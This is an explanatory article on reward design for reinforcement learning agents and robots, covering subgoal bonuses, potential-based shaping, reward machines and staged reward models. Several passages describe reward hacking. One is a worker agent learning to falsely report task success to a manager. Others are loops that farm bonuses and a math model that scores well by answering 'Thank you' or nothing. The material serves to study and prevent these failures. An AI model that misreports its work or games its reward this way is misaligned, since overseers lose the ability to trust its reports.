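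The worker's obedience also has to be measured, and how it is measured matters more when the worker can write. HIRO computes the worker's distance from its goal using the robot's position, and the program in TextCraft checks the agent's inventory, so in both cases the worker can't change its reward by what it says. An orchestrator that never acts in the environment may have only the sub-agent's report to go on. Suppose a worker succeeds in cleaning the cup 70% of the time and earns 1 whenever its manager accepts the subtask as complete. If the manager believes every report, a worker that reports honestly earns 0.7 on average, and one that always claims success earns 1. Training on the manager's approval would teach the worker to make false claims, and it could earn the same reward without going to the sink. If the manager checks the cup before giving the reward, false claims earn nothing.

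Frozen workers don't learn to misreport in this way, although they may already do it for other reasons. A manager trained only on the final outcome also has some incentive to check workers' reports, because it earns nothing if a dirty cup ends up in the cabinet. A bonus for finished subtasks weakens that incentive. If the bonus is based on those reports, the manager earns it for each false report it accepts, even when the task fails, and may lose it by checking the cup.

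## Rewards for reaching subgoals and how they change what is learned

A designer can also reward subgoals without using managers and workers, by adding a bonus to the task reward whenever the agent reaches one. Whether the agent still learns to finish the task depends on how the designer calculates the bonus.

### A bonus the agent can collect again

Suppose the agent can pick up a cup on its first turn and finish the chore on its tenth. The designer gives it 5 points for finishing and 1 point for each pick-up, and γ is 0.95. An agent that does the chore earns

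1 + 5 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 4.15

An agent that picks up the cup, drops it and picks it up again forever earns a point on every second turn:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.26

A larger final reward would help only if it exceeded 14.7 points for this chore and 24.5 points for one that takes 20 turns.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

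The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a simplified case with four positions in a row and the goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal is worth 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, for a net gain of 1 point. Without discounting, an agent can earn unlimited reward by moving back and forth.

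### Rewarding a change in potential

The remedy is to take away as much for lost progress as the agent gained for making it. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that represents how far the task has come, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is potential-based shaping.

Let Φ be 1 while the agent holds a cup and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cup now earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. Dropping it on the next turn earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.95 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing overall. The agent that does the chore gains 0.95 when it picks up the cup, loses 0.05 on each turn it holds the cup, and loses 1 when it puts the cup away. These amounts also cancel after discounting, so its return is 5 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 3.15, the same as without shaping.

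Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, for any potential the designer chooses, a policy is optimal for the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal for the original reward.

For an episode that ends after N turns, the proof takes one line. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards and finds

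shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Shaping adds the potential of every state between the first and the last when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the final potential is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped and original rewards are not hackable with respect to each other.

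Klassen gives a version that also covers tasks without an end. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + F + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal and the true advantage of every action is unchanged.

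Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if the designer knows nothing more about how the environment works, any added reward that is not potential-based can make a suboptimal policy the best one in some task. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Porteus published the original result in 1975, and the converse depends on an assumption about the environment's transitions that later work weakened. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing every reward change that preserves a given task's optimal policies. A designer who knows the kitchen well may find a safe bonus of another form, but potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

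### How shaping can speed up learning

If shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, it can only help by making the advantages easier to estimate. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is its advantage under the optimal policy, so the agent can judge the action from a single turn. HiPER's residuals are similar but use learned values. But a designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, so in practice Φ has to be a rough guess.

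Ng and colleagues tested such guesses in a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, with a reward of −1 per move. One of their potentials was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of how many moves it would take to go straight to the goal. If t is 20, the potential is −18 at the start and −14 after the first flag. Since γ was 1 in this experiment, each flag earned the agent 4 points as soon as it picked it up. These are bonuses for subgoals, but the agent can't collect one twice because the state records which flags it already has.

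In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that an agent that starts with its value estimates set to the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. A poor potential can therefore lead the agent into dead ends at first. It doesn't change the best policy, but training may stop before the agent has found that policy.

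Whether shaping has any effect on language-model agents depends on the training algorithm. With the usual γ of 1, shaping changes the total reward of each run by −Φ(s₀), as long as the final potential is zero. In GRPO, every run in a group starts from the same state, so subtracting the group average cancels this change. Shaping helps only if the trainer calculates a separate return from each turn onward. It then subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows state s, which reduces noise if Φ predicts that return well.

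### Where the guarantee ends

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the final reward even when that reward is wrong. If a grader checks only whether there is a cup in the cabinet, an agent that skips the washing and finishes on turn 7 earns 5 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 3.68, compared with 3.15 for one that washes the cup and finishes on turn 10. The designer can give a clean cup a high potential, but the agent that washes the cup loses that potential at the end, so skipping the wash is still better. Ordinary bonuses don't necessarily preserve the best policy, so a bonus of 1 for washing the cup on turn 5 could add 0.81 and make washing the better choice. The designer would then have to make sure the agent couldn't dirty the cup and wash it again to collect another bonus.

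The proof also requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to prefer the ending with a reward of 0.

An episode's step limit makes this mistake easy to miss. Suppose γ is 1, a clean cup has a potential of 6, and the designer sets the potential to zero when the agent completes the chore but not when time runs out. An agent that finishes earns 5, while one that washes the cup and then stands at the sink until time runs out earns 6. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero for whichever state an episode ends in, even if that state has a different potential when the agent passes through it in other episodes.

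Common ways of processing rewards can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. If the training code replaces negative rewards with zero, dropping the cup no longer has a penalty, and the pick-up loop is worth 0.95 × 10.26 ≈ 9.74 again. Dividing every reward by the same constant is harmless, but subtracting the average reward from every turn favours longer or shorter episodes, because it adds or removes a fixed amount per turn. Rescaling rewards during training can also cause problems if the scale changes between the pick-up and the drop.

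### Reward machines

The flag grid worked because the state recorded which subgoals the agent had completed. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of record into a general tool. A reward machine is a small state machine that runs alongside the environment and tracks the agent's stage in the task. A labelling function detects events, such as "the agent is holding a cup". Each event can move the machine to another stage, and the current stage determines which reward the agent gets.

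In the main example, the agent must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a stage where nothing earns a reward and moves to a second stage when the agent picks up coffee. Reaching the office in that second stage earns 1 point and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration in either stage ends the episode with no reward.

A machine for the cup task could look like this:

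| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup yet | The agent holds a cup | Cup found | 1 |
| Cup found | The cup is clean | Cup cleaned | 1 |
| Cup cleaned | The clean cup is in the cabinet | Finished | 5 |

No other event changes the machine's state, so the agent can earn each stage's reward only once and only in this order. After the agent has found a cup, dropping it and picking it up again earns nothing, and neither does putting it in the cabinet dirty.

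The agent has to know the machine's current stage, because picking up a cup earns a point in the first stage and nothing in the second. The reward is Markov only if the agent's state includes the stage as well as the kitchen. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that standard algorithms such as Q-learning still apply to this combined state, because the stage summarizes how far the agent has advanced.

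The reward machine format doesn't stop a designer from writing a bad reward, however. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a machine with a single stage can express any reward that depends only on the current step, and a point for every pick-up is such a reward. The cup machine prevents the loop because no path leads back to an earlier stage. The format also has limits, since a machine with a fixed number of stages can't keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

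Even bonuses that the agent can collect only once can change which policy is best. In the two-cup example from the discussion of recursive optimality, fetching the near cup takes 3 turns and leaves 10 more to finish the task, while fetching the far one takes 5 and leaves 4. With γ = 0.95 and 5 points for finishing, a one-time pick-up bonus makes the near cup the better choice if it is larger than about 7. A bonus of 1 wouldn't change the best choice here, but the designer can't be sure of that without knowing both routes.

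Designers can avoid this by using the machine to calculate a potential. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that treats the machine as a small decision process, computes the value of each stage by value iteration, and uses that value as Φ. If the cup machine had only its final reward of 5, the values of its three stages would be 4.51, 4.75 and 5. The agent would earn 0 for moving on to the next stage and lose between 0.23 and 0.25 points on every turn without progress. It would get useful feedback on every turn, and the best policy would stay the same. The values are crude because the method treats each stage as a single step, although finding a cup may take far longer than washing it.

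All of this depends on the labelling function. If it labels a bowl as a cup, the machine moves to the next stage anyway. In a simulator, the program can read the events directly, but a robot with a camera needs a learned stage detector.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

A designer can't easily list the stages of a mathematical proof in advance, so researchers train a process reward model to score each step. According to Yang and colleagues, these models first learned from human judgements of individual steps, which later work replaced with cheaper but often less accurate estimates. Adding up the scores as in an ordinary return brings back the repeated-bonus problem, because an agent can collect more reward by writing more steps that score well.

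*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of step scores with their minimum. Suppose one solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two steps that score 0.6 each. The first has the higher sum (1.9 versus 1.2), but the second has the higher minimum (0.6 versus 0.1). The minimum makes sense for mathematics because a single wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero.

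In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight before adding the scores up:

weight = exp(−r/T) / sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps

With T = 0.1, as in their experiments, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The first solution gets a total of about 0.1005, almost exactly its minimum. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

In one wrong solution from their training runs, the first three of nine steps were preliminary thinking and the rest tried to solve the problem. The step scores added up to 2.54, so training on the sum made the opening steps more probable even though the answer was wrong. The lowest score was −0.70, and training on the minimum made every step less probable. Models trained on the sum learned to produce only the preliminary thinking and never solve the problem.

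Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using step scores, a check of the final answer, or step scores plus a final-answer check on a tenth of the problems. The results below use the minimum for step scores and show the average accuracy on five benchmarks for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
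|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Step scores | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Final answers | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores and a tenth of the final answers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores matched the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. When training used the sum of the step scores instead of their minimum, it collapsed at training step 25, whether or not it also used some final answers. By training step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below the base model's 39.5%.

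The combined reward did best for all three models, but the 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the model trained with the combined reward scored 82.5% and the two alternatives scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, its average is less than one point higher than theirs. For the other two models, the combined reward still leads the final-answer reward by more than three points without AMC23.

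Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run that used only step scores, the model eventually learned to score well without solving problems. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, this happened at training step 270, when the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these answers high scores because it scores each step without access to anything that follows.

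Scoring a solution by its lowest step score doesn't discourage this either, because adding a step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A single step that scores 0.9 therefore beats a complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.8. Summing the step scores has the opposite problem, since it rewards a model for adding steps. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the empty answers in the main experiments. In another run, where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed within five training steps after the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct.

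The method was tested only on mathematics, and it may suit household chores less well. An agent that opens an empty drawer has taken a poor step, but it can still finish the chore perfectly. Because the method values a run by its lowest step score, a score of 0.1 for opening the drawer limits the value of the whole run to 0.1, however well the agent does afterwards.

### Rewards that depend on the current subgoal

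Whether a step is useful can also depend on the stage of the task. Walking to the sink is progress once the agent has a dirty cup, but not while it is still looking for one. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) presents SKILL-LR, in which a language model writes a reward function that takes the agent's current subgoal into account.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison tested their method in small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. A language model first proposes several ways to divide the task, and they train an agent on each one to see which works best. Three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than a more detailed list of five. The language model then writes several candidate reward functions and chooses one after the system tests them in the environment.

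During training, a second model looks at an image of the grid on every turn and predicts which subgoal is active. The reward function uses this prediction to evaluate the turn. A recurrent network then learns to predict the return of the whole episode under these language-model rewards, and the agent's reward for each turn is the change in that prediction:

rewardₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ₊₁) − F(zₜ)

where z describes the state, the action and the subgoal. (F here is the network's prediction, not the shaping reward.)

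The terms in the middle cancel, as in potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The shaping theorem doesn't apply, though, because the agent trains on these rewards instead of the task reward, and the final prediction isn't set to zero. The agent therefore learns to end the episode where the predicted return is high. That leads to the right behaviour only if the language model's reward function ranks outcomes as the task does.

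In DoorKey, over four training runs per method, SKILL-LR came close to the maximum return within a few hundred thousand frames, sooner than PPO on the task reward alone and two earlier methods for redistributing rewards, RUDDER and LaRe. It also learned faster and more consistently than a version whose language-model reward was based on the whole task instead of the current subgoal. This comparison is the most informative because the two versions otherwise work alike. Given enough time, however, agents trained on the task reward could end up about 5% ahead of SKILL-LR. This would be expected if the new reward made the task easier to learn but slightly changed the best policy, though four runs are too few to establish this.

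The harder test, Unlock-to-Unlock, has two keys and two doors. SKILL-LR achieved the highest return and success rate, and PPO improved much more slowly. The other comparisons are weak evidence because the competing methods' return predictors broke down numerically. LaRe and the whole-task version finished only one of three runs, and RUDDER finished none. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison had disabled the drop action to simplify the task, so no agent could have exploited a loop of picking up and dropping a key.

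To train a model to recognize subgoals in DoorKey, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison labelled them with a rule that read the simulator's internal state and chose "pick up the key" whenever the agent wasn't holding it. The rule was wrong when an agent opened the door and then dropped the key, because the agent no longer needed it. The trained model correctly chose "reach the goal" from the image. A reward machine would have avoided the mistake without a trained model, because it would already have moved past the stage for finding the key.

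## Reward models that recognise the stage of a robot's task

A robot in a real kitchen has only camera images and its joint positions, so a program cannot directly check whether the cup is clean. A staged reward model estimates the stage of the task from video and converts it into a progress score. The training data usually come from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task. Every frame needs a label for how much of the task is done, and elapsed time is the easiest label to obtain.

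### Why elapsed time is a poor label for progress

Time-based labelling gives a frame recorded t seconds into a T-second demonstration the label t/T. Nobody has to watch the video, but the same stage of a task can get different labels because demonstrators pause, retry and work at different speeds. If one person picks up a cup quickly, another drops it several times first, and both then work at the same pace, the successful pickup gets a higher label in the second demonstration.

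| Demonstration | Cup in hand | Cup clean | Cup in the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 s, label 0.2 | 40 s, label 0.8 | 50 s, label 1 |
| Slow | 60 s, label 0.6 | 90 s, label 0.9 | 100 s, label 1 |

When the robot holds the cup, it has reached the same stage in both videos, but the labels are 0.2 and 0.6. A model trained on both to minimise squared error would predict about 0.4 for that image. The slow demonstration's label also rises from 0 to 0.6 while the person keeps dropping the cup, so the model learns to score fumbling as progress.

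In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in T-shirt folding. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. They accept that elapsed time may be a good enough label for a short task of fixed length, such as picking up a cup.

### SARM: a stage, then progress within the stage

SARM measures progress using subtasks that people mark in the video instead of elapsed time. For T-shirt folding, annotators watched the overhead view and recorded when each subtask began and ended. They divided each of 500 demonstrations into five subtasks (grab the shirt, move it to the centre, flatten it, fold it, put it in the corner) and each of another 200 into eight, mostly by splitting the folding into smaller steps. The training set excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes.

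The label for a frame is then

label = P + α × τ

where α is the average share of a demonstration that the current subtask takes, P is the sum of those shares for the subtasks already finished, and τ is the fraction of the current subtask's time that has passed. In the cup example, finding the cup takes 20% of one demonstration and 60% of the other, for an average of 40%. Cleaning averages 45% and putting away 15%. The label when the robot has the cup in hand is now 0.4 in both videos, and halfway through the cleaning it is 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.625.

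This fixes the labels at the boundaries between subtasks, but time still determines the labels within each subtask. The label rises while the slow demonstrator fumbles, though only to 0.4.

The trained model has to produce the same score without annotations. It receives the robot's joint positions, the first frame of the episode and eight more frames at one-second intervals. Only the first frame is marked with its position in the sequence, which makes it harder for the model to infer progress from elapsed time. One network assigns a probability to each stage and picks the most likely one. A second network takes that stage as an input and estimates τ, and the formula above gives the score. A mistake about the stage can distort the score badly. With τ estimated at 0.5, the score is 0.625 if the model picks "clean the cup", but 0.925 if it wrongly picks "put the cup away".

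Demonstrations rarely show anything going wrong, so SARM borrows a method from ReWiND, an earlier reward model that uses time-based labels. During training, some video clips end with a few frames played backwards, and the model has to lower its score as the shirt appears to unfold.

### Choosing which actions to imitate

The simplest way to train a robot from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to copy every recorded action. It copies the fumbling too. Chen and colleagues used SARM's score to decide how much each piece of a demonstration should count. For a stretch of 25 actions, a little under a second, they calculate

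progress gained = score after − score before

A stretch that loses progress gets a weight of 0, so the policy does not learn from it. A stretch that gains more than 0.01 gets a weight of 1. Only the best 5% of the demonstrations match that pace, which would complete the whole task in about a minute and a half. For gains between 0 and 0.01, the weight rises linearly from 0 at two standard deviations below the average gain to 1 at two standard deviations above it. If the average gain is 0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.004, a stretch that gains 0.004 gets a weight of (0.004 + 0.002) / 0.016, or about 0.38.

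They tested this on 200 hours of T-shirt folding, which needed no annotation because the reward model scored it. All policies started from Pi0, a general-purpose robot policy with public weights. The table shows successes in 12 trials after the full training run.

| Training method | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all demonstrations | 1 | 0 |
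| Plain imitation of demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted by ReWiND's score | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted by SARM's score | 10 | 8 |

The improvement over plain imitation is too large to be due to chance. The advantage over ReWiND is less certain. If the two policies were equally good at folding crumpled shirts, a gap at least as wide as eight to three would still occur about one time in ten. Keeping only the short demonstrations helped with flat shirts but not crumpled ones, perhaps because a quick demonstration can still contain poor flattening.

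This method trains the policy only to copy actions that a person once took, not to maximise its score. A flaw in the reward model can therefore make the policy copy the wrong actions, but can't lead it to find new ones that exploit the flaw. In a small test, the same group also used SARM's score as a reward for reinforcement learning and reported an improvement over further imitation. The task was to lift a cube in simulation and had only two stages, so the result is little evidence of how well reinforcement learning would work for folding shirts.

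### SARM2: shared actions and learning from the robot's own attempts

SARM needs new annotations and a new stage classifier for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces task-specific stages with a vocabulary of 21 action primitives, such as "pick", "fold", "pour" and "insert". The primitives were drawn from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks and account for more than 90% of that time. A further category covers everything else. One classifier can then recognise "fold" whether the robot is folding a shirt or a pair of shorts.

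A second network estimates progress, guided by the predicted primitive. It has ten small sub-networks, called experts, and uses two at a time. Primitives with similar movements share a rule for choosing experts, so folding and inserting can rely on different ones. Removing the stage classifier raised the average squared error on demonstrations of ten test tasks from 0.020 to 0.034.

The training label, however, is again based on elapsed time. SARM2 predicts the share of steps remaining, written as −(T − t)/T, which equals the elapsed-time label t/T minus one. In the cup example, holding the cup would be labelled −0.8 in the quick demonstration and −0.4 in the slow one. Chen and colleagues preferred this label because it made the model easier to adjust to attempts of different lengths.

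They compensate partly by having people label the robot's mistakes. After training a first policy by imitation, they record about 100 of its attempts and divide each into segments marked as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. They do this only once, and it takes two to three hours per task. The reward model learns from these labels and then scores every later attempt without human help. In each round, the robot makes 50 to 100 attempts, the model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the policy. A person still has to reset the scene between attempts.

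The update keeps the original policy fixed and trains a small network to correct its actions, with a penalty on large corrections. The network learns from whether each attempt succeeded as well as from the progress scores. Both choices should limit how far the policy can drift towards behaviour that merely scores well, although the experiments did not test this directly.

The table shows successes on two tasks. The methods in the last three rows start from the same policy and add three rounds of the robot's own attempts. Reinforcement learning had already improved that policy using SARM2's scores for the demonstrations. Robometer is a general-purpose reward model based on a much larger vision-language model, adjusted here with the same human labels.

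| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Imitation weighted by SARM2's score | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Own attempts, final outcome only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Own attempts, Robometer's score | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Own attempts, SARM2's score | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

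Using the final outcome alone added almost nothing, as expected on tasks that last a minute or more. Crumpled shorts remained the hardest case. Chen and colleagues explain that the model often fails to detect whether another tug has made the cloth flatter, so its score stays level or becomes noisy when the robot needs guidance.

SARM2's results look less general than the paper's summary suggests. Its error is about 44% lower than that of ReWiND, which was trained on the same ten tasks and had an error of 0.036. The 80% reduction reported in the summary, against the strongest baselines, holds only for the general-purpose models before adjustment. The two tasks used for policy training are also among those where the classifier is most accurate, at 97.5% for shorts and 96.2% for the whiteboard. It identified the right primitive only 70.9% of the time for setting a table and 57.7% for putting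 away an umbrella.

### Grana: subtasks in words, and credit that survives a failure

A fixed vocabulary can't describe every new task. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, let the user write the subtasks as ordinary sentences in the preferred order. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters reads the list, looks at the video and selects the subtask that the robot has yet to finish. It then estimates progress on that subtask, and the two answers give

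whole-task progress = (k + p) / K

where k is the number of completed subtasks, p is the progress on the current one and K is the total number. Each subtask has an equal share, however long it takes. A robot halfway through washing the cup scores (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 in every video.

Grana's labels also reflect failures within a subtask. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly. During a suboptimal stretch, such as when the robot holds a screw at the wrong angle, the label rises at a twentieth of the normal rate. When the robot loses its work on the current subtask, for instance by dropping the screw, p falls to zero.

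Cao and colleagues give an example from the assembly of a toy aeroplane, which has nine subtasks. Six are complete when the robot starts to insert a screw. After about eight seconds, p has reached 0.88 and the whole-task label is 6.88/9, or 0.76. Then the screw slips. The label falls to 6/9 and stays there for 19 seconds, while the robot picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole and puts it back. A time-based label would have kept rising. When the robot inserts the screw, the label reaches 7/9.

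The formula assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. If an attached wing fell off while the robot was working on the screw, the score would be too high unless the model selected the wing again.

Annotating this way took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 when people assigned numerical scores directly. The labels also improved Robometer, a model that Cao and colleagues did not design. Training it on their labels instead of its original ones raised how often it scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one from the same subtask, from 63.9% to 83.8% for the aeroplane and from 76.0% to 87.0% for a toy car. The model was otherwise the same, so the gain must come from the labels, but each figure relies on only 12 poorly executed moments.

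Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks. On 50 new tasks, with no further training, its typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer. They then adapted Grana, SARM, SARM2 and Robometer to five longer assembly tasks of up to 18 subtasks, using 15 labelled recordings per task. Grana had the lowest error on all five. When tracking the assembly of an aeroplane, it was off by about 0.31 of a subtask, while Robometer and SARM2 were off by about half a subtask and SARM by about three-quarters.

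The effect on policies is smaller and less certain. For the aeroplane and the car, Cao and colleagues weighted each recorded action by the progress it made, much as in SARM. In the first round, which mixed demonstrations with corrected attempts by the robot, the Grana-weighted policy completed 7 of 12 trials on each task. Unweighted imitation completed 5 on each, and the policy using SARM2's weights completed 4 and 5. In the second round, every new attempt in the training data had succeeded, so final outcomes could not separate good actions from bad ones. The Grana-weighted policy still completed 9 and 8 trials, compared with 6 and 5 for unweighted imitation. Grana did better than unweighted imitation in all four comparisons, but only by two or three trials each time.

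In offline reinforcement learning on two tasks new to the reward model, policies trained with Grana succeeded in 13 of 20 and 8 of 12 trials, compared with 10 and 5 for policies trained with the best competing reward models.

When Grana scores a recording, it can use later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes it easier to distinguish a failed attempt from a pause. Later frames aren't available when a robot needs a score while it acts, but a smaller version of Grana did work live in one test. It monitored a robot assembling a toy tractor and, when progress stalled or the robot skipped a step, chose the most promising of four predicted futures. The robot completed 9 of 10 assemblies with this help and 2 of 10 without it. The test didn't include another reward model for comparison, so some of the gain may come from planning ahead, regardless of which reward model is used.

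### RoboLongR: the order of the stages

An image can look like success even when the robot skipped an earlier step. A closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot put the object inside, and a closed cabinet looks the same whether the cup inside is clean or dirty. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen from the lead author of SARM and SARM2) therefore trains the reward model to take into account what the robot did earlier.

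One training method cuts each successful demonstration into segments and sometimes swaps two of them. For example, "find the cup, clean it, put it away" becomes "find the cup, put it away, clean it". Frames before the swap keep their labels, and every frame from the swap onwards gets a label of zero. The same images appear in both versions, so the model can't predict the labels from single images and relies on a recurrent memory instead.

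RoboLongR sets these segments without human annotation. In the first round of training, it divides each video into equal parts and labels frames with (t/T)², so these labels too are based on elapsed time. In the second round, it cuts the video where the rate of predicted progress changes most sharply, and uses its own rescaled predictions as labels.

Swapping segments can also teach the model something false. When a robot sets a table, it doesn't matter whether the fork or the glass comes first, but a video with those steps swapped is still labelled with zeros. An attempt that goes wrong and then recovers is also labelled with zeros.

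Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 recordings of real robots. They tested it on 18 other simulated tasks. For each task, they first trained a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then trained it further with PPO, using the progress score as the reward. The success rates are averages over 150 trials per task.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
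| Imitation only | 7.8% |
| PPO with the final outcome only | 6.8% |
| PPO with LIV, a general image-and-language score | 2.9% |
| PPO with stage prediction and a penalty for going backwards | 20.1% |
| PPO with ReWiND's score | 22.6% |
| PPO with RoboLongR's score | 31.8% |

RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND was widest on tasks where one step physically depends on another, with success rates of 37.8% and 23.6%. On tasks with a flexible order, the rates were 25.9% and 21.6%. Without the swapped segments, RoboLongR's overall success rate fell to 24.3%, the largest drop from removing any one component. On a real robot arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials over four tasks, compared with 10 for ReWiND. On one of those tasks, storing an object in a drawer, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2 of 10.

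### Correcting attempts that score high and fail

PPO trains the policy towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which can expose mistakes in the reward model that no demonstration revealed. RoboLongR catches some of these mistakes by flagging any failed attempt whose score rose above 0.65 at some point. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, it updates the reward model once to push the scores in those attempts towards zero. Requiring three in a row keeps a single unlucky failure from changing the reward.

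The correction needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded, but that doesn't show where the score went wrong. If the robot opened the drawer properly and then closed it empty, the update also lowers the score for opening the drawer. Removing the correction reduced average success from 31.8% to 28.4%, which is still higher than ReWiND's average. ReWiND had no such correction, so the other parts of the design account for most of the lead over ReWiND.

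The correction can miss a different flaw. RoboLongR rewards the policy with its progress score at every step, not the change in the score, and success ends the episode with no bonus. If a robot finishes in 100 steps while its score rises steadily from 0 to 1, its return is about 27 with the paper's γ of 0.99. Another robot that raises its score at the same pace, but stops at 0.6 and waits until the limit of 500 steps, gets a return of about 45. Its score never passes 0.65, so nothing flags the attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour long, unfinished attempts and that the correction doesn't remove this incentive. Rewarding the change in score, as potential-based shaping does, would remove the benefit of waiting.

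### Accuracy on video and reliability during training

Researchers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores with the labels on demonstrations left out of its training. Because successful demonstrations move forward almost all the time, a model can do well on this test without being able to recognise a failure. SARM without the backward-played frames had a slightly lower error on demonstrations than the full version (0.008 against 0.009), but it was worse at sorting 36 of the robot's own attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It got 30 right, while the full version got 35 and ReWiND got 27. In one failed attempt, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway, and ReWiND gave the result a high score.

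RoboLongR and ReWiND had almost equal errors on correct demonstrations, at 0.023 and 0.021. But when Chen and colleagues paired each demonstration with a version in the wrong order, RoboLongR scored the correct one higher 90% of the time and ReWiND only 55%. This test favours RoboLongR, which was trained on similar swaps. RoboLongR also scored recordings of real failures clearly lower than valid attempts on three of four tasks. On the fourth, wiping a board, its score rose somewhat near the end of a failed attempt because the board looked as if the robot had finished.

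Video tests can still be useful if they include failures. In Grana's offline reinforcement learning, reward models with lower errors on the 50 new tasks led to policies that did as well or better on both robot tasks. Cao and colleagues suggest using the error to decide which reward models to try on a robot. That is a reasonable first filter, but the evidence covers only four reward models and two tasks, so it can't replace the robot trial.

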